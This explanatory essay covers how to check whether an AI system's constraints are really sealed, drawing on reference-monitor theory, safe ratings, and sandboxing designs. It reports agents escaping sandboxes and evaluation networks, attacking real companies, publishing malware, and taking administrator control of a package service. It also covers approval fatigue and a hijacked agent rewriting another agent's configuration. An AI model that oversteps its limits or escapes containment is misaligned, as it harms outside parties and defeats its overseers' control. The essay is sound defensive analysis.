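# How to tell whether an AI system's constraints are really sealed against change

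## What sealing an AI system's constraints means

A constraint on an AI system is a limit on what the system can do or tends to do. Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for help with weapons, run coding agents (AI systems that carry out computer tasks on their own) inside restricted software environments, and test hacking skills on closed networks. They often also claim that the network is isolated, that nobody can remove the safeguards, or that the rules are locked. A seal is whatever is meant to support such a claim, either by stopping people from changing or bypassing the constraint or by showing that somebody has. Makers of safes, locks and secure computers have long worked on this problem, and much of their vocabulary applies to AI. With AI, however, the sealed system may itself search for a way out, and a developer who publishes a model can never take it back.

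Suppose a developer wants to keep a model off the internet during a test. The developer could write in the model's instructions that it has no internet access, or run it on a machine with no cable, wireless link or neighbouring computer that could connect it to the internet. The logs from the two setups can look the same even after a thousand runs, because a model that has been told it has no access may never try to connect. But the instructions don't block a connection, so if one exists, the first model that tries it will get through. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports such a case. The company had told its Claude models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither the company nor its testing partner knew about had left the access live.

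The disconnected machine has structural isolation, meaning that no usable path exists, whatever the system inside believes or attempts. The machine with the reassuring instructions has apparent isolation, meaning that a usable path remains even though someone has stated or assumed the separation, or observed it in ordinary use. To tell which kind is in place, an observer has to search for a path, either by tracing the cables and routing rules or by sending traffic out to see whether it arrives, because the system can behave well in both cases. If the traffic doesn't arrive, the test shows only that the path it tried is closed.

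### Where constraints sit and who might change them

Some constraints are stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A refusal learned in training exists only as a pattern across those numbers, so there is no separate line of code that a developer could lock. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, changes the weights and can change the refusal too.

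Other constraints sit outside the weights. The system prompt contains instructions that the operator, whoever runs the model, places before each conversation. A configuration file holds settings that the surrounding program reads when it starts, such as which folders the model may write to. The surrounding software may also screen requests, ask a person for permission, or confine the model's actions to a sandbox, an environment in which the computer permits only certain files and connections. Network equipment can block traffic to all but a few addresses. Hardware can also impose limits. For example, a machine may have no network card, or a chip may start only software signed by the chip's maker.

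These places differ in the kind of limit they can provide. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes the environment, where sandboxes and network controls set a hard boundary on what an agent can reach, from the model, where training and system prompts affect only what it tends to do. Even a very strong tendency can occasionally fail. The hard boundary, in turn, depends on someone building and configuring it correctly.

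Whether a constraint is sealed also depends on who or what might change it. An outside attacker can plant instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. The operator can usually rewrite the system prompt and settings, so a constraint held only there is not sealed against the operator. A later user may try to talk the model out of a rule, or may switch off a check that gets in the way. The model itself can get around a constraint, as when Anthropic saw Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, though nobody had asked them to escape. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) also warn that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

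With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, the distinctions between these people mostly disappear. Whoever downloads the model is its operator and its user, and can also be its attacker. The developer's filters and network rules stay on the developer's servers. The developer also cannot recall the model. Tse and colleagues note that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse that decision.

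*Tamper Resistance* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996) compares the security modules that banks keep in supervised computer rooms with pay-TV smartcards. Fairly simple protection was enough for the bank modules, even though a service engineer could have disabled it, because the rooms were watched and service visits were closely controlled. Smartcards needed stronger protection because opponents could take many of them home and work on them unsupervised. Downloaded model weights need stronger protection for the same reason.

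### Preventing, delaying and revealing a change

Sealing an AI system's constraints can mean preventing a change to them, delaying it, or revealing that it has happened. A developer may well claim one of these but have evidence for another.

Strict prevention is rare, and it usually comes from something being absent. Anthropic observes that if passwords never enter a sandbox, nothing inside can leak them, whether the threat comes from a user, an attacker or the model. Most barriers only delay what they are meant to stop. Researchers studying safeguards in open-weight models have used "durable" to cover both prevention and delay. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) counts a safeguard as durable if changes to the weights cannot remove it, or if removing it that way is significantly harder. The two meanings have very different implications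 for someone deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

Engineers of physical devices have a finer set of terms. Weingart, in *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems* (2000), sorted protections into three types:

- A tamper-resistant device works like a bank vault. Thick steel makes the thief bring tools and spend effort.
- A tamper-responding device works like a burglar alarm. It senses the intrusion and acts on it, by calling for help or, where no help is near, by erasing the secret it holds.
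- A tamper-evident device lets the intruder in but leaves a trace, as with white paint that bleeds red when someone cuts it. The foil under the cap of a medicine bottle is the household version: anyone can tear it, and hardly anyone can put it back.

Each type fails in a different way. Weingart notes that the owner of a device that is only tamper-resistant may never learn of a break-in if the thief removes the traces. Tamper evidence is useless unless someone regularly inspects the device and knows what to look for.

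Delay is worth having mainly because it gives someone else time to act. Anderson, in *Locks and Alarms* (2020), recounts how a gang drilled through the 20-inch concrete wall of a safe deposit company in London's Hatton Garden in 2015 and left with £14 million in diamonds. The concrete did slow them down. But the ringleader had tampered with the security system beforehand and used a phone jammer to block the alarm signal, and no wall keeps people out if they can work undisturbed for a whole weekend. A barrier that only delays is therefore adequate when

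delay > time to detect the attack + time to respond to it.

Combining types can help satisfy the inequality. If an attack takes several days, regular inspections of a tamper-evident layer on top of a tamper-resistant one may expose it before the attacker finishes.

For a model that runs on its developer's own servers, the detection and response times on the right-hand side can both be fairly short, because the developer can monitor use and cut off an account. For downloaded weights, nobody is there to detect the attack or respond to it, so the right-hand side has no limit. A delay may still deter attackers with little money or patience. But only one attacker has to get past it, because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a single modified copy can spread to many users.

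### The form of a checkable claim

Lampson, in *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security*, argued that there can't be any absolute notion of a secure system, because people have different needs for security, just as there is no absolute notion of a legal act, since an act may be lawful in Britain and unlawful in the United States. Anderson makes the same point with a question to put to anyone who calls a device secure: "secure against whom and in what environment?" A claim that answers such questions has this form:

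> Property P holds against attacker A with resources B for time T, if assumptions S hold.

A, B and T together make up the threat model, a statement of who might try to change the constraint, with what access, skill, time and money. Anderson illustrates the range with four imaginary burglars. The least capable is Derek, a 19-year-old addict who wants something he can sell today. The most capable leads a dozen trained agents with explosives and a government's technical support. Designers of bank and computer-room defences mostly plan for someone in between, a skilled professional thief who may have a cleaner's help, so a bank learns very little from evidence that a lock always stops Derek.

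Whether a system's constraints count as sealed can depend on the attacker's resources, even when the system stays the same. On a benchmark that tests whether planted instructions can hijack an AI agent, Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded against its model Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, and in around 5–6% of cases when they could make 100 attempts and adapt as they went. Quoting only the lower figure would understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

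The assumptions S include the trusted base, which is every component that must work correctly for the seal to hold. For an AI agent in a sandbox, this might mean the operating system, the sandbox software, the network rules and the administrators who hold the passwords. Each must do its job, be impossible to bypass, and be protected against tampering. A small trusted base is easier to check than a large one. In Anthropic's tests, the network configuration was part of the trusted base regardless of what the prompt said about internet access, and it was the part that had gone wrong.

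Safe manufacturers have long sold products on claims of this kind, and Qi and colleagues present the TL-15 rating for safes as an example for AI developers to follow. The rating means that a safe withstood skilled attackers with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. According to the manufacturer American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, two testers must open the door or make a hole of at least 6 square inches to defeat the safe, and only time spent using a tool on it counts. The retailer Safe and Vault Store says the testers have the manufacturing blueprints and may take a safe apart beforehand.

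The TL-15 rating is narrower than a buyer might guess. Under ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), the TL-15 test covers only the door and front face. A safe whose body has also passed is rated TL-15X6, and other classes cover resistance to cutting torches and explosives. A jeweller whose alarm brings the police within ten minutes, and whose safe stands in a concrete alcove, can still work out from the TL-15 rating that the safe will probably do, which would be impossible if the label just said "burglar-proof".

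One object can also need several claims. The US government approves steel containers for classified papers and weapons. The DoD Lock Program's *Introduction to GSA approved Security Containers* gives three figures for the Class 5 model: 10 minutes against forced entry, 30 minutes against covert entry (which an ordinary user would miss but a trained inspector could find), and 20 hours against surreptitious entry (which even the inspector would miss). A Class 6 container, typically used for documents, has no forced-entry requirement, while one type built only for weapons has only that requirement. Presumably this is because a stolen secret does most damage when its owner doesn't know it is gone, whereas a missing rifle is a problem either way. Similarly, "nobody can remove this AI safeguard without our noticing" and "nobody can remove this AI safeguard" are separate claims and need separate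 evidence.

Now take the vague claim "the safeguards cannot be removed". The first step is to turn it into a property that a test could find to be false. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends a similar conversion, from a policy under which users "are not allowed" to do something to a requirement that safeguards must prevent them from being able to do it, and advises developers to state the threat actors and assumptions alongside. For the remaining parts, a real example is at hand in Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), a training method intended to make safeguards in open-weight models hard to strip out. Using the limits that Qi and colleagues report for TAR, the claim becomes:

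> An attacker who has the weights and changes them only by fine-tuning for up to 5,000 steps cannot raise the model's score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge much above random guessing.

Set beside the safe rating, its parts line up as follows.

| Part of the claim | TL-15 safe | Model trained with TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Property P | Door stays shut; no 6-square-inch hole in the door or front face | Score on the knowledge test stays near random guessing |
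| Attacker A | Two skilled testers who know the design | Someone who has the weights and can fine-tune them |
| Resources B | Hand tools, picks, drills up to half an inch, grinding points, pressure devices | Limited computing power; TAR's developers tried 28 attacks, mostly variations on fine-tuning |
| Time T | 15 minutes of tool use | 5,000 training steps |
| Assumptions S | The burglar attacks from the front, without a torch or explosives | The attacker edits the weights in no other way; the test measures the knowledge that matters |

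The rewritten claim is much weaker than "cannot be removed", but much more useful, because one successful attack within its stated limits would refute it. Qi and colleagues defeated TAR with small changes to how they ran the fine-tuning. The claim doesn't cover attackers who delete parts of the network instead of retraining it, attackers who continue to step 6,000, or harmful requests unrelated to biology. It also needs a number in place of "much above", like the 6 square inches in the test for safes.

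Training steps measure work rather than time. A step is one update to the weights, so 5,000 steps might take a day on one machine and far less on a cluster. A US rule on storing controlled drugs, *Physical security controls for non-practitioners* in the Code of Federal Regulations, measures a safe's resistance in labour, requiring 10 man-minutes against forced entry and 20 man-hours against lock manipulation. For model weights, the nearest equivalent would be a sum of money or an amount of computing.

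Claims of this form also go out of date, usually because B has changed since the certificate was issued. Anderson writes that the typical bank vault is certified to resist attack for ten minutes, but a local fire department can get through in two with a modern angle grinder. Weingart held that any judgement of a physical security system needs repeating periodically, and cited a US government standard for cryptographic equipment that was due for review every five years. Five years is a very long time in AI, and the AI Security Institute wants developers to plan regular reassessments from the start, because new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) can invalidate a result that was sound at release.

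## Where a constraint is enforced and who can change it

Every constraint needs an enforcement point, a component that permits or refuses each action the constraint covers. A developer's claim that a rule is locked depends on whether every relevant action passes through the enforcement point and on who can alter that point. Computer scientists worked out the requirements for such a component more than fifty years ago, for shared computers.

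### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same computer at the same time. Guards and locked rooms kept outsiders away from the machine, but they couldn't stop a user with a legitimate account from writing programs to get at other people's files. James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) set out what a defence against that user would need. (This is not the Anderson who wrote about smartcards and burglars.) An AI agent raises much the same problem because it already has an account and runs commands, so keeping outsiders away from the computer doesn't constrain it.

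The proposed defence was a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use. A coding agent's row might have "read, write" under the project folder, "run" under the test suite, and nothing under the payroll database.

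James Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism that does the checking:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system consults it on every access.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

An attacker who can tamper with the monitor can add a permission to the list, and the monitor will then let the attacker through. Any program that can skip the monitor becomes part of the security apparatus, and someone has to protect and check that program too. If the monitor is too big to check, nobody can know whether it always works correctly, so there is no basis for certifying the system.

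His example of a system that failed on all three counts was GCOS III, an operating system for a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory. But to read a file or print something, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory checks switched off, even when it was acting for a user. So not every access went through the monitor. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor ran to 200,000–300,000 instructions, far too many to check. The system was also open to tampering, since testers had already broken into it several times.

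### What Saltzer and Schroeder added

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed eight design principles for protection mechanisms. They meant the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a closer look.

Their principle of complete mediation repeats the requirement that the system check every access, and adds that this includes accesses during startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Startup is easy to forget, as flaws in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent for users' own machines, show. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had consented to anything. In the most direct case, the program read a project's settings file during startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. The trust prompt itself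 worked but appeared too late. Each fix made the program leave the project's settings alone until the user had accepted the prompt.

Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended it because a mistake that opens an unwanted access path won't show up in normal use, since normal users don't try improper paths. Someone has to find the mistake by reading the code line by line, which is only practical when there isn't much code.

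Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system starts from no access and lists what it permits. If an administrator forgets to list a permitted action, a legitimate request fails, the user complains, and the administrator fixes the list. When a system lists forbidden actions instead, an action left off the list stays allowed and probably nobody notices. Many coding agents rely on a list of dangerous commands, which is the riskier approach.

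Least privilege means giving each program only the access its job requires. Separation of privilege means requiring two keys, which different people can hold, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat the protection. Open design means that security should not depend on keeping the mechanism secret, so sceptical users can examine it before they rely on it. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) complains that sandbox products rarely come with thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how much to trust them. He praises Anthropic's account of its own sandboxes as an exception.

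Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". A reference monitor depends most on those last two principles.

### Four places to put a rule

Suppose a company has an AI agent that buys supplies, and wants a person to approve any order above €50,000. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposed design for governing agents in regulated businesses, ranks four places where the company could put that rule, from weakest to strongest:

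1. In the prompt, as an instruction in ordinary language.
2. In the orchestration code, the program that runs the model and passes its requests to tools. The agent may find another route to the same result.
3. In the tool, so that the ordering function refuses large orders whoever asks.
4. Outside the agent's process altogether, for instance in a gateway or in the permissions on the company's purchasing account.

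The ranking follows fairly directly from the reference monitor's conditions. A prompt contains no enforcement point, because nothing in it can block an action. The further the check is from the model, the fewer ways the model has to alter or avoid it. But a tool that blocks an action is a strong barrier only if no other tool can do the same job, and a coding agent with a general command line has many ways to do most jobs. A check outside the process may also lack the information needed to evaluate what it allows, as when data leaves through an approved domain.

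Besanson argues for this ranking but does not test it. The experiment in *SARC* simulates a purchasing agent that places 1,000 orders in each of 50 runs. When checks came only after the fact, an average of 26.8 orders per run broke the €50,000 rule. No orders broke it with a rule in the orchestration code, a separate policy engine, or the full SARC design. So the experiment found no difference between layers that Besanson ranks differently. It could hardly have found one, because the simulated agent was given no way around the check.

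A further set of runs made the checks unreliable. When the check missed 10% of violations and enforcement failed 5% of the time, an average of 3.66 forbidden orders per run went through. Multiplication gives nearly the same answer:

26.8 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 3.9.

By this arithmetic, violations depend on both the error rates and the number of opportunities, although Besanson concludes that they no longer depend on the number of opportunities. Twice as many large orders would mean about twice as many violations. A real attacker would also do more damage than the formula suggests, because an attacker would look for the failures, which the simulation distributes at random.

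*SARC* does prove something useful about penalties. A developer might hope to enforce a rule by training or programming an agent to count violations as very costly. Suppose a risky action gains G, except that with probability ε it breaks the rule and costs M. Its expected value is (1 − ε)G − εM, which is above zero whenever

ε < G / (G + M).

If the gain is €1,000 and the penalty €1 million, an agent that maximises expected value will take the gamble whenever the chance of a violation is below about one in a thousand. A bigger penalty lowers that threshold but never brings it to zero, whereas a check that blocks the action has no threshold.

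Besanson also says that SARC descends from the reference monitor, but changes one of its conditions. Instead of requiring a monitor small enough to check, SARC keeps a log that another program can compare with the written rules. This comparison covers only recorded actions, so it would miss any action that bypassed both the monitor and the log. *SARC* requires that no such bypass exist, and leaves it to whoever inspects the system to verify this.

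### A validator the agent cannot alter

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) makes the most forceful case for moving checks away from the model. A model reads its safety instructions and an attacker's planted text in the same way, so an attacker who takes control of the model has also bypassed those instructions. Fokou therefore splits the agent into two processes. One runs the model and has no access to files, cannot run commands, and can connect only to the model's provider and the other process. The other, called the engine, validates the model's proposed actions and carries out those that pass. The interface between them offers no way to read or edit the validator, so even a fully hijacked model should be unable to change it.

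The validator checks actions in stages. The first stage is compiled into the program and protects the program's core files. The second applies written rules about which actions and folders to allow. The third runs a pattern matcher alongside a small trained classifier, the fourth uses a second language model, and the last is a person. An action needn't go through every stage, but an error at any stage blocks it.

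Fokou first tested this design with models that refused every harmful request even without the validator. For the main test, Fokou therefore left the model out and sent 280 harmful actions straight to the validator, as a hijacked agent might. The validator blocked 277 of them and allowed all 50 legitimate actions in a separate set. A stricter setting blocked all 280 harmful actions, but also 18 of the 50 legitimate ones. Both settings stopped all 26 attacks aimed at the validator.

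That is much better evidence than an argument alone, but it covers less than the headline claim. The first version of the rules left some password files and system files unprotected. Fokou closed those gaps and added 17 attack patterns before reporting the score, so the score partly reflects repairs made with the test in mind. The test also sent every action through the validator, so it could not show whether an agent could bypass the validator. The software checks for that separately. Each time the agent process starts, it tries several actions that should fail, such as writing a file or opening a forbidden connection, and the system will not run if any of them succeeds. This seems to me a very good practice, and other developers could copy it with little effort.

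The engine's size is a bigger problem, because it contains the validator, all the tools, a web server and browser-control software. The second language model settled about a quarter of the attack cases, and nobody knows how to analyse a language model completely. The validator also doesn't read the contents of scripts the agent asks to run. So *PARALLAX* makes a good case that the agent can't tamper with the validator, but a weaker one that anybody could check the whole engine. Fokou acknowledges that everything depends on the engine, and treats the process for delivering new versions of it as out of scope.

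### How Anthropic contains Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, is a commercial example of these choices. It runs on the user's desktop and works in a folder the user selects. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The core of that operating system is called the guest kernel. The hypervisor, a program on the real computer, runs the virtual machine and isolates it from everything else.

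Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms. Only two would still hold if the agent gained root access (full administrative control) inside the virtual machine, because they operate outside the guest kernel. The guest system enforces the other four, which Anthropic deliberately kept minimal because the outer layers provide most of the isolation.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, the hypervisor isolates the virtual machine from the real computer, while the virtual machine filters its own network traffic, limits the requests programs can make to the kernel, and separates the users of different sessions. If those last three are among the inner four controls, as seems likely, an agent with root access could perhaps switch off the network filter but not escape the virtual machine. For cloud sessions, Anthropic enforces network limits outside the sandbox,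 using a proxy (a go-between for traffic) that the sandbox cannot reconfigure or bypass.

Another strength of Cowork's original design was that no process outside the sandbox had the authority to grant an exception, so nobody could trick one into doing so. Claude Code has a privileged process outside its sandbox that determines, for each command, whether to apply the sandbox. A persuasive planted instruction or a tired user's click can cause that process to run a command unsandboxed.

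Running the agent inside the virtual machine also made Cowork unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, and the agent couldn't help fix the problem. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop, the part that communicates with the model and passes on its requests, to the real computer. Code that the agent writes still runs in the virtual machine. Anthropic says the change had minimal security impact because the virtual machine still enforces file and network controls over that code.

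The argument seems right for code, though Anthropic reports no test of it. But the agent does more than run code. Anthropic says that in the new design, the loop on the real computer also reads and writes files in connected folders, fetches web pages and hosts local plug-ins. A permission system in the application controls that access. In Besanson's ranking, the check on those actions has moved from outside the agent's process towards the orchestration code. A bug in the permission system could now expose files that the virtual machine would have kept out of reach. How much this matters depends on how well Anthropic wrote that system. Anthropic's own experience is a reason for caution, because across its products, standard components such as hypervisors held up, while the flaws appeared in the custom software around them.

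Stronger isolation can also hinder oversight. Corporate security teams found that their monitoring software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

### What a 93% approval rate means

Claude Code originally relied on its users to enforce its constraints. It could read files freely, but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of these requests.

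That number alone doesn't show that users were careless. If a user approves 930 of 1,000 requests and one of the 1,000 is harmful, the approval rate is 93% whether the user approved the harmful request or refused it. To judge how well approval works as a barrier, we would need to know what share of harmful requests users approve, which Anthropic doesn't report. It does report that users paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. A person's approval is therefore an enforcement point that gets weaker with use, and an attacker who can generate many harmless requests can weaken it on purpose.

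Approval also fails when the attacker has already deceived the person. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt that looked like routine work. Claude sent out secret credentials in 24 of 25 repeat runs. The instruction came from the user, so there was nothing suspicious for the model's defences to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits in the environment, on which files the agent could read and where it could send data, would have prevented this.

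One response is to ask users for approval less often. Anthropic added a sandbox in which Claude Code could work without asking, and the number of approval prompts fell by 84%. It later added a classifier that approves safer actions automatically and stops about 83% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. For Cowork, whose users mostly can't read computer commands, Anthropic decided that a boundary should always be on.

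*PARALLAX* describes a system that refuses an action if the user doesn't answer the approval request within five minutes. That is a sensible default, but it doesn't protect against a user who clicks "allow" without reading.

### Who may change the rules

People and agents may be able to change a rule as well as get past it, and sometimes they have every right to change it. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a user called O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara could get at a certain file, we have to check whether he has access now, whether he can change the list of people who have access, whether he can change who can change that list, and so on. If the answer is yes at any level, he can get at the file.

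The chain of safeguards protecting other safeguards has to end somewhere. In a simple shared computer, it ends with the hardware and the supervisor, the trusted program in charge of the machine. The hardware checks every memory access against two numbers that mark the limits of the current program's memory. Only a program running in a privileged state can change those numbers. An ordinary program can switch on the privileged state, but only with an instruction that hands control to the supervisor at the same time, so the ordinary program never runs with the privilege. Someone therefore has to check both the hardware and the supervisor.

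If an AI agent's limits sit in a settings file, anyone who can write to that file can change or remove them, and that may include the agent itself. Fokou cites a documented case in which a hijacked coding agent, GitHub Copilot, wrote malicious instructions into the configuration files of another, Claude Code. Whether the agent can write to the file is among the first things to check, because it is usually easy to move the file somewhere the agent can't edit it.

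Anyone who holds an override key to a constraint can change it. In Cowork, for example, company administrators can set which folders users may open to the agent. This limit can hold against an ordinary employee, but the administrators can change it, and so can anyone who takes over an administrator's account. That is fine as long as the developer says so when making claims about the limit. If the administrators themselves are a concern, the two-key principle applies, so one person proposes a change and another has to approve it.

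People who ship updates have even more power, since they can replace the enforcement point. James Anderson warned in 1972 that if the manufacturer maintained a system's software, nobody could certify that the software had no hidden way in. He planned to put the security functions into one or a few modules and have fully vetted staff write them in a secure environment. A signature can help show who produced an update, but not whether the update is good.

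A model update can change how an AI agent's constraint works even if nobody edits the constraint. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents and surveyed 80. They describe an effect they call "change nothing, change everything", in which the provider updates the model and the agent plans or uses its tools differently, although its builders haven't changed its code, prompts or tools. A prompt rule may therefore work less well after an update. A limit in a tool or a database doesn't depend on the model in this way, but Anthropic points out that the owner of a remote tool can change what it does at any time after a user has approved it.

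Someone should be able to change a constraint, because constraints contain mistakes. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that no one knew how to build a system without flaws. Claude Code needed repairs to its startup, and Parallax's first set of rules left password files exposed. If nobody had been able to change those constraints, the holes would still be there. A rule can also be too strict. The Parallax setting that caught every attack also blocked more than a third of legitimate actions, and users who have to put up with that will look for a way to turn Parallax off entirely.

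A reasonable compromise is to allow changes only by a route that the agent can't use and that leaves a record. ElBendary (2026) proposes one such route in *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening*. Each operation has a contract, a written statement of what must be true before and after an agent performs it. A separate program, the verifier, accepts only the contract with a particular hash, a short code that is computed from the contract's text and changes if anyone edits that text. To bring in a new version, people must approve it, then rebuild and redeploy the verifier. Until they do, the mismatch stops the operation, so an agent that managed to edit its contract would halt its own work rather than gain new freedom.

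The drawbacks are that an urgent repair has to wait for the rebuild and that whoever can deploy a verifier can still change the rules. ElBendary requires each deployment to be traceable to a person or legal entity, which adds tamper evidence. The proposal is supported only by informal correctness arguments and a case study of résumé screening, so it is still unclear how well it resists a determined attacker.

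### One coding agent, four constraints

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. OpenDev's safeguards include instructions in the prompt, a system for asking the user's approval, and a list of dangerous command patterns that its tools refuse to run. Suppose a company uses OpenDev to work on its website and wants to ensure that the agent never deletes customer records. The company uses all three safeguards and adds a fourth by giving the agent a database account that can read records but not delete them.

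| Constraint | Does every deletion have to pass it? | Could the agent change it? | Who else could change it? | How would someone repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: "never delete customer records" | No, because nothing in a prompt can refuse an action | It could ignore the rule without changing it | Whoever edits the prompt; the model's provider, by changing how the model responds | Rewrite the sentence |
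| User approval for risky commands | Only if the program recognises the command as risky | Possibly, if it can write to the saved permissions or settings | Any user who clicks "allow" or chooses automatic approval | Change a setting |
| List of dangerous command patterns | Only if the command matches a pattern | Only if it can alter OpenDev's program files | OpenDev's developers; the company, since the code is open | Add a pattern and install the new version |
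| Read-only database account | Yes, if the agent has no other way into the database | No, unless it obtains an administrator's password | Database administrators | An administrator changes the account |

Bui describes OpenDev's safety layers as independent, so that if one fails, the others still work. That is plausible for ordinary mistakes, since the user may still refuse a command if the model misreads its instructions. But the first three constraints all belong to one program, and someone who can alter that program can remove all three. OpenDev's design also lets the developer who uses it override any safety veto. That is a good choice for a developer tool, but it means those three constraints are not sealed against the operator.

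Approval has an extra weakness because OpenDev can remember permissions and reads some settings from the project, where a coding agent normally needs write access. The company should find out exactly where those files are and move them or make them read-only. The list of dangerous patterns allows anything that nobody thought to forbid.

The database account is different, because the database refuses the deletion whatever has happened to OpenDev. Most of the checking should therefore go into the condition in its row, that the agent has no other way in. Programmers quite often leave an administrator's password in a settings file or an old script, and if there is one in the project folder, the read-only account protects nothing. Once the company has searched for stray passwords and tried a deletion on a test copy of the database, it can make a claim in the form of the previous section:

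If the agent can reach only a read-only database login, and the database enforces its permissions correctly, even someone with complete control of OpenDev cannot use it to delete customer records.

The claim covers only deletion. The agent can still read the records and might copy them somewhere else. The company will also have to delete some records, for instance when a customer asks. It could give the agent a second account that can delete them, but that would make the claim false. It would be better for an administrator to delete those records by hand.

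## Isolation that was believed complete and was not

Like the protection in the database example, network isolation depends on the agent having no other way in. Between 20 and 28 July 2026, three experienced organisations (OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, or AISI) discovered that AI agents they were testing had acted against real companies or people on the internet.

All three had been running cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can break into computers. Evaluators often switch off the filters that would block this behaviour in a product, to see what the model can do without them. Many of the tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. With the filters off, the network's isolation is the main protection for outsiders.

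### Isolation that nobody had built

Anthropic had wrongly told Claude that its practice network was offline, and also described it as a simulation. The network belonged to Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

Anthropic looked for escapes in its own evaluations only after OpenAI announced one on 21 July. It began reviewing 141,006 runs on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April, so the connection to outside systems had been open for at least twelve weeks. The two affected organisations that Anthropic was able to contact hadn't noticed anything.

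Four of the six runs hit the same real company, whose website turned out to match the name of a company Irregular had invented for the exercise. When Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, it attacked the real one and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malware to the public registry for Python software, where it stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one that belonged to a security company. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

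The prompt's statement that there was no internet access may have done more harm than saying nothing, because it led Claude to treat real systems as parts of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the malware would be wrong if the internet were real, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. Opus 4.7 worked out in all four runs that its target was real, and carried on. The research model stopped when it realised its target was real, but it had already broken in. The models' judgement failed as a barrier in all six runs. Anthropic is somewhat encouraged by the newest model's behaviour, but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

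Watching the runs would probably not have exposed the open connection. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts such incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At that rate, someone who watched 1,000 complete runs would see no incident at least nine times out of ten:

0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90.

The logs were also full of attacks because the model's task was to attack. Irregular found that existing monitoring tools flag most of a model's legitimate actions in such a test, which makes a real attack hard to pick out.

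By contrast, one attempt to connect to an outside address from inside the practice network would have revealed the problem in seconds, whatever any model did. Logging outbound traffic would also have worked, because anything that leaves a network with no intended outside connection is a fault, and nobody has to decide whether it's malicious. Anthropic lists checking all internet paths beforehand among the measures it or Irregular could have taken. When two companies share a test, one of them has to be responsible for that check, or each may assume the other has done it.

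Irregular had checked the fictional company's name against existing companies and websites, but missed the real site because few people knew of it. Even a thorough check can go out of date, since somebody could register a matching name the next day. Irregular now wants to repeat the check before each run.

### A permitted service treated as part of the wall

Unlike Anthropic and Irregular, OpenAI had built real barriers. Its sandboxes had no direct internet connection, and network controls blocked outbound traffic. But agents need software packages for their work, so OpenAI ran JFrog Artifactory, a commercial product, as an internal package service that agents could use instead of contacting public registries.

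The permitted connections therefore looked like this:

sandbox → package service → internet.

Blocking direct traffic from the sandbox to the internet does not close this route. The isolation held only as long as nobody could make the package service forward requests it should have refused. The service was therefore part of the trusted base, and it had flaws that neither OpenAI nor the manufacturer knew about.

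According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the warning signs began more than two months before the company understood what had happened:

- **8 May:** An agent with an impossible task tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed.
- **12 May:** Another agent left a note on the service asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board.
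- **26 May:** Agents reached the internet through the service. Around the same time, an internal team saw some of the messages and some forbidden internet access.
- **26 June:** Agents gained administrator control of the service.
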